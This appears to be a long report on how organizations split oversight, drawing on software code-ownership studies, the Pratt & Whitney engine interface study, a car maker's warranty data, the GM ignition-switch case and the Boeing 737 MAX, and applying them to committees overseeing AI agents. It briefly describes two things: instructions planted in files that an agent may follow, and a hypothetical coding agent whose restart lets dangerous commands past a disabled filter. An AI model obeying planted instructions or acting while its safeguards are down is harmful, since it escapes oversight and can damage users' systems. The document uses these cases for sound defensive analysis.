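Later research looked at individual engineers as well as managers. In *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied Vista and its successor, Windows 7. They defined a minor contributor to a binary as someone who had made less than 5% of the edits to it. Binaries with more minor contributors had more failures, possibly because people who rarely work on a binary know less about it.

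*Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) found the link again at Microsoft, in individual source files and folders from Office, Office 365, Exchange and a release of Windows. Its ownership measures excluded bug fixes, and including them made little difference. That counts against the idea that the link exists only because many people edit bad code to repair it. But the number of different managers whose staff had edited a file, a measure closer to those used in 2008, was only weakly related to bugs.

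Greiler and colleagues also report that weakly owned files, in which nobody had made at least half the edits, had six times as many bugs on average. This probably exaggerates the effect of ownership. A file needs at least three editors to be weakly owned in this sense, and most files had only one or two. Weakly owned files are therefore likely to be edited more than average, and heavily edited files have more bugs anyway.

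Outside Microsoft, the link between ownership and faults was less reliable. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found a link in Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser, but its strength varied. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014) tested seven Java systems. At best, fewer than half showed a correlation above the researchers' threshold of 0.5, and module size was a better guide to faults than ownership was. The threshold was demanding, as the file-level correlations in Greiler and colleagues' study averaged only 0.39. But Foucault's group found at most a moderate relationship even among modules of similar size.

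Foucault, Teyton and colleagues tried again in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (2015), using seven other projects, including Rails and jQuery, and identifying the bug fixes by hand to get cleaner data. This time they found a link between ownership and bugs, but the ownership measures added little to simple counts of lines, edits and developers. Between 50% and 79% of the developers in these projects were never more than minor contributors to any module, so counting a module's minor contributors was almost the same as counting everyone who worked on it. In Windows, by contrast, most developers were major contributors to at least one component.

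The closest replication of the 2008 study, by Caglayan and colleagues, examined part of a large commercial database product. Organizational measures again predicted better than churn, with 66.2% precision and 73.1% recall against 62.9% and 61.6%. But bugs found before release, which had predicted poorly for Vista, now did best, with 70.8% precision and 99.0% recall. Neither the depth of master ownership nor the number of organizations with more than 10% of the edits contributed significantly. One reason may be that the researchers examined 4,855 individual functions, which are much smaller than binaries, so several organizations are less likely to have edited the same one.

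The number of people who work on a component is therefore a more dependable warning sign than their positions on the organization chart.

### Formal responsibility and actual involvement

All these researchers inferred ownership from edits, which show who worked on a file but not who was formally responsible for it. A manager whose team made 76% of the edits to a file may have no formal duty to maintain it, and the file's named owner may approve every change without ever editing it.

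According to Bird and colleagues' study of distance, Microsoft practised strong code ownership, with one developer clearly in control of each piece of code from design to maintenance. If that was true throughout Vista, even the binaries with the most scattered edits had someone in charge, and their failures are poor evidence about ownership gaps. They may be better evidence of owners who did not hear about other people's changes (an information gap) or could not refuse them (an authority gap).

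Interviews at Microsoft suggest that scattered edits can be harmless if people plan for them. The Office group discouraged strong individual ownership. Its engineers worked on many files, but an expert in the area had to know about and approve each change. Greiler and colleagues showed engineers which files were weakly owned. The engineers had expected this for many of the files and mostly saw no need to change anything, but they worried about the files that had more editors than they expected. The researchers call the planned sharing collective ownership and suspect that the unexpected cases were non-ownership, where nobody is accountable. Collectively owned files involved significantly more senior managers than files without an owner, so a count of organizations could make a well-run shared file look worse than a neglected one.

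Open-source projects differ in the same way. Foucault and colleagues cite earlier research on Mozilla, whose guidelines required a module's owner to review and approve every contribution. Jenkins, one of the projects in their 2015 study, generally lets its core developers decide what to work on. A reader could not tell from an edit log alone which of these rules a project follows.

Edit logs also leave out people who only review. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* (2016), Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues studied two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. Between 67% and 86% of the developers who contributed to a module had only reviewed other people's changes to it. Modules with more inexpert reviewers tended to have more defects. In a summary of the research, Thongtanunam (2016) adds that accounting for reviewing expertise can reverse the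 link between minor authors and defects. Of the ownership findings, this is the most relevant to oversight bodies, which review far more than they write.

### A control that several committees edit

Suppose a company keeps a list of commands that its agents may run without approval. The security, privacy and deployment committees can all change the list, but none is responsible for it as a whole. In a year they make 18, 12 and 10 changes respectively. No committee made 75% of the 40 changes and each made more than 10%, so the list would count as scattered by the Vista measures. No committee has the duty to check whether two permitted commands are dangerous together, so the list also has an ownership gap, which the Vista binaries probably did not have.

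The Vista research gives the company a reason to examine this list before one that a single committee maintains, but it is a weak reason to merge the committees. If the mistakes come from the number of people making changes, a merged committee with the same members would still make them.

For code with unclear accountability, Greiler and colleagues recommend the easier step of naming an owner who knows about every change, for example by reviewing it, while others remain free to edit. The deployment committee could do this for the list if it includes someone who understands what the commands do. Where a single owner is impractical, the researchers suggest more careful review and testing of code that many people edit.

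The company could find other such cases by comparing its committees' mandates with the change log for each control. A control that no mandate covers needs an owner, even if one committee makes all the changes. If a control has an owner but other committees make most of the changes, the company should ask the owner to describe the latest few changes. An owner who cannot describe them has an information gap.

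## Aircraft engines and cars: design interfaces that no team attended to

Software researchers usually have to infer from edit logs which parts of a product depend on each other. Jet engine designers can identify these dependencies directly, because one part heats, pushes or shakes another. Researchers at an engine maker and a car maker used this kind of information to find interdependent parts whose designers were not in contact.

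### Comparing an engine with its design teams

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) studied the design of the PW4098, a large commercial aircraft engine that Pratt & Whitney based on an existing model. The company divided the engine into eight systems, such as the fan and the low-pressure turbine, and divided the systems into 54 components. Each component had its own design team, and the teams were grouped by system. Six more teams had no hardware of their own and were responsible for making the engine work as a whole.

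Sosa and colleagues first mapped the engine by asking experts which components depended on which others. They counted a design interface wherever one component limited another's shape or passed it force, material, energy or signals. In the low-pressure turbine, for example, vibration can travel from the vanes to the blades. The experts rated each interface in five respects (spatial, structural, material, energy and information) on a scale from −2 to +2, with negative numbers for harmful effects. The researchers added up the ratings, ignoring the minus signs, and called an interface strong if the total was above 4.

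To map the organization, they asked key members of 57 of the 60 teams how often they had requested technical information from each of the other teams, and how critical that information was. They then laid one map over the other, leaving out the six integration teams because they talked to almost everyone.

The experts had identified 569 interfaces. For 220 of them, or 39%, the team whose component was affected reported no direct contact with the team designing the other component. Congruence, in the sense of the earlier formula, was therefore 61%. In the study's online supplement, Sosa and colleagues show where contact was missing:

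| Interfaces | Number | Share with matching contact |
|---|---|---|
| Within one group | 231 | 81% |
| Between groups | 338 | 48% |
| Between groups, strong only | 115 | 54% |
| Between groups, weak only | 223 | 45% |
| Between groups, both systems modular | 110 | 36% |

About 176 of the 220 unmatched interfaces were between groups. Across the whole engine, teams were more likely to discuss strong interfaces than weak ones, but between groups the difference could easily have been due to chance. In later interviews, engineers said that many strong interfaces with other groups had looked weak to the teams, so nobody had planned how to deal with them.

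Teams had the least contact when both worked on modular systems, which interface mostly with a few neighbours. They had more when one of the systems, such as the controls, ran through the whole engine. A team that depends on nearly every other team has an obvious reason to ask around, which a team with a clearly bounded system may lack.

Teams had too few contacts outside their own groups to cover all the interfaces there, but they did not necessarily choose those contacts badly. Interfaces and contacts were both concentrated within groups, and after the researchers adjusted for that, the two matched better across group boundaries than within them.

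### Costly gaps and harmless ones

Missed weak interfaces typically reduce performance or durability slightly, but the losses add up over an engine's life of 25 to 30 years. Two missed strong interfaces, both between modular systems, caused major setbacks. One put excessive loads on parts in early tests, and Pratt & Whitney had to redesign the parts and rebuild the test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component. Nobody discovered this problem until the first engines had entered service, which made it much more expensive to fix.

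Pratt & Whitney already used a requirements document, which teams updated regularly, to prevent such mistakes. In two cases, teams followed the document and saw no need to meet, but a meeting would have revealed loads passing between their components that the document did not mention. The shared register of rulings suggested earlier for committees would have the same weakness, because it would contain only what somebody had thought to write down.

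Some teams found undocumented links themselves. Seventy-four contacts, 17% of those between component teams, matched no interface on the experts' map. For instance, designers of the low-pressure turbine realized they needed to meet a fan team because a planned test would send high loads through the engine. Several of these contacts concerned critical interfaces that the experts had missed. A manager who relied on the experts' map might have cancelled those meetings as unnecessary.

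Many missing contacts were probably harmless. Teams may not need to discuss an interface that hasn't changed since the previous engine. Information can also travel through a third team, and the supplement's figures imply that this was possible for roughly 150 of the 220 unmatched interfaces. But the researchers found signs of teams using such go-betweens only within groups, and most of the gaps were between groups.

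Teams can fail to consult each other about an interface even when someone is responsible for it. Every component had a team, and the integration teams were responsible for the whole engine, so the two setbacks look more like coordination gaps than ownership gaps. Even so, managers responded to the study by assigning clearer ownership, which suggests that the general duty to make the engine work had not been specific enough. For the next engine, they set up new teams or extended the duties of existing ones to cover critical interfaces between groups. One team took on the loads that spread through the engine when a fan blade breaks off.

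### A car maker's coordination deficit

Sosa and colleagues did not test whether gaps generally led to worse engines. Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010), in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, tested whether gaps led to lower quality at a major car maker, measuring quality by warranty repairs.

A survey like the one at Pratt & Whitney was impractical. According to the trade publication Reliable Plant, the researchers needed cars that had been on sale for at least a year, and the design of those cars had started as much as five years earlier. Many of the engineers had since changed jobs. The company rejected a study of emails and phone records as too intrusive. The researchers instead used engineering change orders, which engineers file when they release or alter a part.

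*In-house Globalization* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2011), a follow-up using the same data source, describes how the researchers mapped the vehicles. The company divided a vehicle into 243 subsystems, such as the front suspension and the steering wheel. The order for a new part listed all the parts that had a physical or functional interface with it, so the researchers treated two subsystems as closely connected if they often appeared in the same orders. The orders also named the engineers involved, so the researchers could map who worked with whom. A subsystem had a coordination deficit if its links to other subsystems were stronger than the links between the engineers responsible for them.

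In the 2006 model year, subsystems with a larger deficit had more warranty incidents. The coefficient was 2.44 (p < 0.01), with controls that included an earlier year's incidents, the number of parts and engineers, and the share of new parts. The deficit ranged from 0.001 to 0.291, and the difference between those extremes corresponds to about 0.7 incidents, compared with an average of 4.54. A more typical difference of one standard deviation corresponds to 0.17 incidents, just under 4% of the average. The researchers had already found the relationship in the 2005 model year.

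This is a small effect, and some of it may not come from coordination. Subsystems with many connections tended to have larger deficits (a correlation of 0.52), and the 2006 model that tested the deficit did not control for how connected a subsystem was. Hopp made the stronger claim in Reliable Plant that roughly 20% of design problems "can be traced to inadequate communication". Industry managers had told Hopp that design causes about 40% of quality problems, so poor communication would account for about 8% of all quality problems. A correlation cannot establish causes that precisely. A count of incidents also gives little idea of their severity, and a loose trim panel is much less serious than an ignition switch that can turn off the engine, as happened at General Motors.

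The subsystems with the most warranty problems were those of intermediate complexity. According to Hopp, everyone expects the most complex systems to be difficult and pays attention to them, while simple ones need little coordination, so people overlook the ones in between. A company that holds joint reviews only for its most powerful agents could similarly overlook an ordinary agent with a moderate number of tools.

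The follow-up study examined the car maker's division of design work among sites in different countries. With each additional site, the odds that engineers would complete a change order late rose by about 38%. Engineers made more design errors when the company spread a highly connected subsystem over more sites, but slightly fewer when it did this with the least connected subsystems, possibly because it could give the work to specialists. If oversight is similar, dividing it causes the most problems for the failure modes that are most closely related.

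### How the evidence compares with software research

These studies have better evidence of dependencies than most of the software research does. Programmers may change two files together for many reasons, but the engine experts could name the force or heat that linked two components and rate its importance. The engine survey also covered phone calls and conversations, which the researchers at IBM and in the two company projects could not observe.

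The car study has less of an advantage here because its map of communication came from formal records, so it would miss informal conversations, much as the software studies did. It measured harm better than the engine study, which offered only examples. Cataldo and Herbsleb write that researchers have shown that mismatches reduce the quality of both airplane engines and cars. That claim is too strong for engines, since Sosa and colleagues themselves called for systematic research on how mismatches affect performance.

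### Should an organization match its product?

Pratt & Whitney's eight groups for eight systems are an example of what management scholars call mirroring. The mirroring hypothesis, which is related to Conway's law, predicts that a product and the organization developing it will have matching structures. In *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization*, Leo (2019) explains that mirroring appeals to managers because teams may need less deliberate coordination if a product consists of largely independent modules.

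In their review *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (2016), Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin found that a match between the structure of the organization and that of its product was common in companies but not universal, and that open collaborative projects, most of them software, often worked without it. They also concluded that companies in fast-changing industries do better when they know about more than the parts they make. Betz and colleagues describe interviews at seven industrial organizations, including parts of Ericsson, Volvo and Bombardier. Most interviewees said that their organization often mirrored the product and that the match was important for putting the parts together.

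The engine study gives a reason not to rely on the organization chart to find interfaces that no team attended to. The chart matched the engine's structure almost perfectly, yet teams had no direct contact about 39% of the interfaces.

A mismatch can even be useful. *Organizational Structure, Subsystem Interaction Pattern, and Misalignments in Complex NPD Projects* reports a simulation of teams searching for a good design. In modular products, projects with a hidden dependency between subsystems took longer to settle on a design than projects whose communication matched the product, but they produced better designs. Unnecessary communication affected neither quality nor speed in those products. Because the result concerns the search for good designs, it offers little reassurance to an oversight body, which has to notice a dangerous combination before it causes harm.

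### When familiar parts fit together in new ways

A company whose organization matches its product can run into problems when the product changes. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components fit together, which they called architectural knowledge. While a product is new, engineers have to think about both. Once the design settles, they learn whom to ask about what, and which information they can ignore. These habits become part of the company's structure and routines, and they save time as long as the parts fit together the same way.

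When a new product connects familiar components differently, each group still recognizes its own component and carries on as before. Nobody reports the new connection, because the company set up its communication channels before the connection existed. In a passage that Sosa and colleagues quote, Henderson and Clark warn that learning about such changes is "unlikely to occur naturally" and may need explicit attention from managers. Henderson and Clark drew their evidence from makers of equipment for aligning patterns on silicon wafers, an industry in which established firms repeatedly lost their lead to newcomers.

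The PW4098 had a similar problem on a small scale. Many components were supposed to stay where they were in the earlier engine, but the heat and loads passing between them changed. Teams in the same group noticed these changes because they were close to the work and shared colleagues, but teams in different groups had fewer chances to find out.

A new design can require many new contacts. *Interplay between product architecture and organizational structure* estimates that a new architecture for another large engineered system would need 55 more links between teams, an increase of 25%, and 38 more within teams.

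An oversight structure designed for chatbots could fail in this way when a company starts using agents. Suppose the company in the earlier examples set up its three committees when it had only a customer-service chatbot. The security committee decided who could log in, the privacy committee decided which conversations to keep, and the deployment committee checked samples of the chatbot's replies for errors and offensive language. The security committee had little reason to read those samples, because a reply was only text on a customer's screen.

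The company then gives the same model a command line and a set of credentials. Every item that the committees used to review still exists and has the same owner. But a reply can now be a command, and the damage it can do depends on the credentials. Judging that risk requires both the deployment committee's knowledge of what the model tends to write and the security committee's knowledge of what the credentials allow. The old samples will not reveal the problem, because a command that deletes a database can be polite and free of errors.

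The files an agent reads can also affect its actions. An attacker may plant instructions in a customer's file, and the agent may follow them when it reads the file. The privacy committee is used to asking who may see a file, and would have to start asking what the file might make the agent do.

If the deployment committee's mandate already covers "harmful replies", its trouble with the delete command comes from a lack of information, which rewriting the mandate would not provide.

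Sosa and colleagues suggest that managers document how the parts of a product are connected in each generation and look for connections that are new or have disappeared. The company could do this before it turns the chatbot into an agent, by listing what the model will newly be able to read, change or trigger. It would then name the committees that need to discuss each new connection and check that they do. The engine experts missed some critical interfaces that designers later found, so the people who build and run the agents should be able to add to the list.

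## The General Motors ignition switch: a safety defect treated as a convenience problem

A list of connections between parts helps only if it reaches the people who assess problems. Some employees at General Motors (GM) understood by 2001 that turning off a car's ignition would also disable its airbags. The engineers who assessed complaints about a faulty ignition switch in 2004 and 2005 did not understand this, and they treated the fault as an inconvenience. GM did not recall the cars until 2014.

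The lawyer Anton Valukas set out the findings of GM's internal investigation in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). A year later, GM admitted to a detailed statement of facts in a settlement with prosecutors, who attached the statement to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The admitted facts are the safer source because prosecutors also had to accept them, whereas Valukas chaired a law firm that was already GM's outside counsel (Insurance Journal, 2014) and later represented GM in the settlement.

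### How the switch disabled the airbags

GM's specification required a torque (twisting force) of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the key from Run to Accessory. A spring and plunger inside the switch supplied the resistance. Early versions repeatedly failed the supplier's tests in 2001 and 2002. The engineer in charge approved the switch anyway because he did not want to delay production or compromise the switch's electrical performance. GM put it in the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars.

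A driver's knee could knock the key out of Run while the car was moving. The engine stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the module that controlled the airbags shut down. Drivers noticed the stall immediately, but the loss of the airbags became apparent only in a crash.

GM recalled about 700,000 cars in February 2014 and more than 2 million by March. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) gives a total of 8.7 million US vehicles, probably because it includes later recalls for similar switches.

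By September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the frontal airbags from inflating. GM's compensation fund approved 124 of 473 death claims, according to Just Auto. The approved total is higher partly because the fund also covered pedestrians and people in other vehicles, as its administrator testified in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015). According to Autoblog (2015), the fund also made no technical evaluations, so the 124 approved claims are not a count of deaths that engineers traced to the switch.

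### Who could order a recall

GM's written procedure divided recall decisions among five bodies:

| Body | Job | Power over recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Product Investigations | Investigate suspected safety problems in cars on the road | Could present a case to the status review |
| Investigation Status Review | Weekly meeting of an engineering director, a quality director and a lawyer | Could advance a case or drop it |
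| Field Performance Evaluation Team | Gather the information needed to carry out a recall | None |
| Field Performance Evaluation Review Committee | Make a preliminary decision on whether a safety defect existed | Could recommend a recall |
| Executive Field Action Decision Committee | Three vice presidents who made the final decision | Could order a recall |

Once GM determined that a defect was related to safety, it had five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which could also require a recall. No employee could report a safety defect to NHTSA until the vice presidents had decided that one existed, and the vice presidents normally saw only cases that the status review had advanced. Separate committees considered changes to cars still in production.

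### Stalling becomes an inconvenience, 2004–2005

Customers, journalists and GM's own test drivers all reported stalls. In November 2004, GM opened an engineering inquiry into a fix for new cars. The engineers considered stalling a "customer convenience" issue, a phrase from Valukas's report quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. They reasoned that drivers could still wrestle a stalled car to the side of the road, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

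That classification meant a fix had to justify its cost. The engineers decided that none of the options was "an acceptable business case", since each would cost too much, take too long and leave some risk of the key turning. GM even rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, and did not adopt it until the 2010 model year. The Cobalt's performance manager, who was not thinking of the airbags either, argued that cost should not matter because losing power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem. His view did not prevail.

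In March 2005, the engineers took their proposals to two committees for production changes. One, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, had members from across the vehicle's systems so that they would notice when a problem affected other functions. According to Valukas, its members saw a presentation with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM closed the inquiry that month without acting.

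In the summer, Product Investigations took the stalling problem to the status review. Nobody there seems to have realized that the airbags lost power too. The members decided that stalling was not a safety concern and dropped the case, so it never reached the vice presidents.

GM instead sent dealers a bulletin offering a key insert, which only about 430 customers received. The senior manager of Product Investigations kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, so a dealer who searched for that word would not have found the bulletin.

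GM had sometimes treated stalling as a safety problem. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, pointed out to Valukas that GM's top recall committees had approved a recall for stalling alone in May 2004. In March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect by itself. The ignition switch also caused a loss of power steering, but GM did not extend the recall to cover it.

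### The airbag investigation, 2006–2011

In April 2006, the engineer in charge of the switch authorized a version for new cars with a longer plunger, which increased the torque needed to turn the key. Cars already on the road kept the old switch. Contrary to GM's usual practice, the engineer did not change the part number, so nobody could tell the two versions apart without opening them. According to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain*, a new number would have alerted investigators.

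Several people had already died in Ions and Cobalts whose airbags did not inflate. In February 2007, a Wisconsin police officer who had examined one of the cars reported that its ignition switch seemed to have been in the Accessory position, which had disabled the airbags. Researchers at Indiana University suggested the same explanation in April and cited GM's bulletin.

NHTSA asked GM about the airbags that spring. An airbag engineer who worked mainly with GM's lawyers began tracking the crashes, and in May Product Investigations put the issue before the status review, which had dropped the stalling problem two years earlier. Product Investigations did not follow up at the time, so again the issue did not reach the vice presidents for a decision.

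In May 2009, the airbag module's supplier told GM that in one fatal crash the module had recorded the ignition as Off, which might explain why the airbags failed. The airbag engineer, a company lawyer and a member of Product Investigations heard this, but none of them could order a recall. By early 2011, GM's lawyers knew that several cases involved an "anomaly" in the ignition. They arranged a July meeting with Product Investigations, whose senior manager assigned an investigator. By March 2012, the investigator had made little progress.

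### A known defect outside the recall process, 2012–2014

In March 2012, a group of engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault in old Cobalts. One of them noticed how easily the key turned, so they bought scales for weighing fish at a bait shop and measured the force needed to turn it. An electrical engineer in the group then found the old complaints and the 2005 bulletin in GM's records. The next day he reported that the switch had probably caused the airbags to fail. More precise measurements in May confirmed that most of the tested cars from model years 2003 to 2007 did not meet the specification.

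GM's safety director, its senior safety lawyer and the senior manager of Product Investigations now knew about the connection. Product Investigations could have taken the case to the status review immediately, as it had in 2005. Instead, the group held meetings outside the formal process to choose a remedy and find out why newer cars were unaffected. When the investigator asked the switch engineer whether anything had changed, he said nothing relevant had. In April 2013, a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt confronted the engineer with X-rays of an early switch and a later one, which showed plungers of different lengths.

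GM still waited for its own expert's conclusions and for the supplier's documents. The case entered the status review on November 5, 2013. The vice presidents considered it on December 17 and asked for more study, although everyone involved knew by then that a recall was inevitable. They approved one on January 31, 2014, 87 days after the case entered the process. GM had told NHTSA that this stage took 13 days on average.

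General Motors admitted that it had missed the reporting deadline by about 20 months, and it forfeited $900 million. The last of the 15 deaths it acknowledged happened during that delay.

### Cost, records, concealment and culture

Cost mattered in 2005 largely because the engineers thought the problem was an inconvenience. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told senators that the debate over cost arose because people failed to recognize a safety defect. But cost may also have influenced the classification. A company must notify its regulator of a safety defect and usually pay for a recall, which gives employees a reason to call the problem something else. The wording of the bulletin shows that at least one manager was thinking about the regulator.

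GM's records were poor. It sorted reports into NHTSA's 24 broad categories, none of which was for ignition switches. Reports of fatal crashes ended up under "Engine and Engine Cooling" or "Unknown", according to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. Some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Yet the electrical engineer found the complaints and the bulletin in about a day. Someone who suspected the switch could use the records, but until 2012 few people had a reason to look there.

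Investigators misunderstood why newer cars were safe because the part number had not changed, but the decisions of 2004 and 2005 came earlier. The unchanged number also didn't hide the danger in the older cars, which GM had measured by May 2012. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, emphasized that Valukas had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. In the later settlement, GM admitted that several managers and lawyers had kept a known defect out of the normal process, which is hard to reconcile with an account in which one engineer did most of the concealing.

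Valukas also blamed a culture of avoiding responsibility. One witness described the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others (GM Authority, 2014). The switch had passed through so many committees that Valukas could not work out who had made the decisions (NAFUSA, *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014). This explanation is general enough to fit almost any delay, but the culture did not hold up every defect for years. By GM's own figures, the average time from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall was 84 days in 2012.

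The misclassification, together with ignorance about the airbags, best explains GM's inaction before 2012. After that, the responsible managers understood the danger and chose to delay.

### Would different committees have caught it?

Redrawing the boundaries between committees would probably not have been enough. GM already had a committee whose members were supposed to notice effects on other parts of the car. The status review saw both halves of the explanation, the stalling problem in 2005 and the airbag problem in 2007.

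NHTSA was organized differently and missed the connection too. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that two NHTSA employees read the Wisconsin officer's report in 2007 without noting the possible link. The employee monitoring the airbag failures left in 2008, and nobody took over the task. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) blames information silos, but also the staff's poor understanding of modern airbags.

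Both organizations mainly had an information gap, because the people judging the problem did not know which systems lost power when the ignition switch was in the Accessory position. GM also had a coordination gap between the engineers who had dealt with stalling and those who tracked the airbag failures. The Cobalt's performance manager had an authority gap, because he saw a hazard but could not overrule the business case. The managers who delayed in 2012 had no such gap, because they could have sent the case towards the vice presidents at any time.

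It is harder to argue that there was an ownership gap, because Product Investigations was responsible for suspected safety problems in cars on the road, which would include airbags that did not work. But this duty depended on somebody suspecting a safety problem, and people had less reason to suspect one once GM had classified stalling as an inconvenience.

After the scandal, GM appointed a single head of vehicle safety, added 35 investigators and set up a programme for employees to raise concerns. A head of safety may not hear about a problem that others have classified as an inconvenience. The reporting programme is more promising in this respect, because an employee such as the performance manager could use it to challenge the classification.

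### How an agent failure could reach the wrong committee

When a company divides oversight by risk type, somebody has to classify each problem before the specialists examine it, usually by its most visible symptom. The classification determines which committee sees the problem, what its members ask and how much they will spend on a fix. At GM, the engineers compared the nuisance of stalling with the cost of preventing it, and they could not have learned about the airbags from that comparison.

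The imaginary company with three committees and an AI company with its own list of risk categories could both make the same mistake. Suppose employees complain that a coding agent sometimes freezes and restarts during a task. The help desk calls this a reliability problem and sends it to the deployment committee. Its members find that each restart wastes about two minutes and give the fix a low priority.

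However, each restart also shuts down the filter that blocks dangerous commands, and the agent starts working again before the filter does. The security committee discovers that some of these commands have gone through. It looks for an attacker because it usually deals with attacks, and it has no reason to ask the help desk about freezes.

To prevent this, the company could treat the first classification as provisional. Before the deployment committee closed the case, an engineer would list everything else that stops when the agent restarts. If the list included a safeguard, the case would also go to the security committee. The company could not do this for every complaint. NHTSA received about 330 complaints a day and set aside roughly 90% of them after an initial screening that the Inspector General judged inadequate. But the company could do it for complaints that keep recurring.

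The company should also record incidents by both component and symptom, so that someone investigating the filter would find the complaints about restarts. When engineers correct the restart program, they should give it a new version number, or later investigators may not understand why the forbidden commands stopped.

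## The Boeing 737 MAX: a design change reviewed in separate parts

A version number helps only if reviewers check that the version in use is the one they assessed. Boeing lettered each revision of the software requirements for MCAS, a flight-control function on its 737 MAX airliner. The company's safety assessment covered the requirements only up to Revision C, but the aircraft entered service with Revision E, which let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move a control surface on the tail about four times as far. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

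The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the fullest account of the oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) adds internal Boeing emails and interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The documents it cites are therefore more reliable evidence than its judgements about motives.

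Oversight of the MAX was split largely by lifecycle stage. Boeing designed the aircraft, certification staff checked the design, and a separate FAA group decided what pilots had to learn before flying it.

### How MCAS worked and how it grew

Boeing developed the MAX in response to a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were too large for the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a fast, tightening turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but the rules require the force to change smoothly. Boeing solved this with MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the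 tail.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched between them from flight to flight. If the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. An earlier version of MCAS, which Boeing had put on the KC-46 military tanker, used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped if the pilots pulled back on the column.

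In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions:

| | Original MAX design | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | High only | High and low |
| Conditions for activating | High angle of attack and high G-force | At low speed, high angle of attack without high G-force |
| Largest stabilizer movement | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

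False sensor readings set off MCAS in both crashes. It activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the Indonesian flight, Lion Air 610, and four times on Ethiopian Airlines 302. The House committee cites Indonesian investigators, who found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations with no response from the pilot.

### Who reviewed which part

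US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private parties, including a manufacturer's own employees. Most aviation authorities do something similar to get expertise they lack. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this work for the FAA. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, who also had their own certification work across five families of Boeing aircraft.

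The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It initially kept approval of the two safety analyses most relevant to MCAS, one for the stabilizer and one for the flight control computer. In December 2016, it delegated approval of the stabilizer analysis to Boeing's unit. In January 2017, it rejected a draft of the flight control computer analysis because of errors, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

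The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to delegation, provided the regulator stays engaged. But its members believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

| Body | Its part of the work | What it knew about the stronger MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers and programme leaders | Designed MCAS and assessed its safety | Leaders approved the change on March 30, 2016, but the chief project engineer did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly |
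| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Approved delegated work | At least four prepared, reviewed or received internal documents about MCAS between 2015 and 2018 |
| FAA office for Boeing | Approved the work it kept and supervised the delegated work | Boeing says it told the FAA about the low-speed extension, but the certification plans did not describe it |
| FAA Aircraft Evaluation Group | Assessed pilot training and assumptions about how crews would respond | The official who dealt with the pilots' manual did not know about the change when Boeing asked to remove MCAS from it |

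The exchange in the last row took place on March 30, the day of the redesign. Boeing's programme leaders met at 8:00 that morning and approved the stronger MCAS. At 11:16, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the Aircraft Evaluation Group to ask permission to remove MCAS from the manual, and an official there agreed. The House committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about that morning's decision.

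### Assessments that fitted the earlier design

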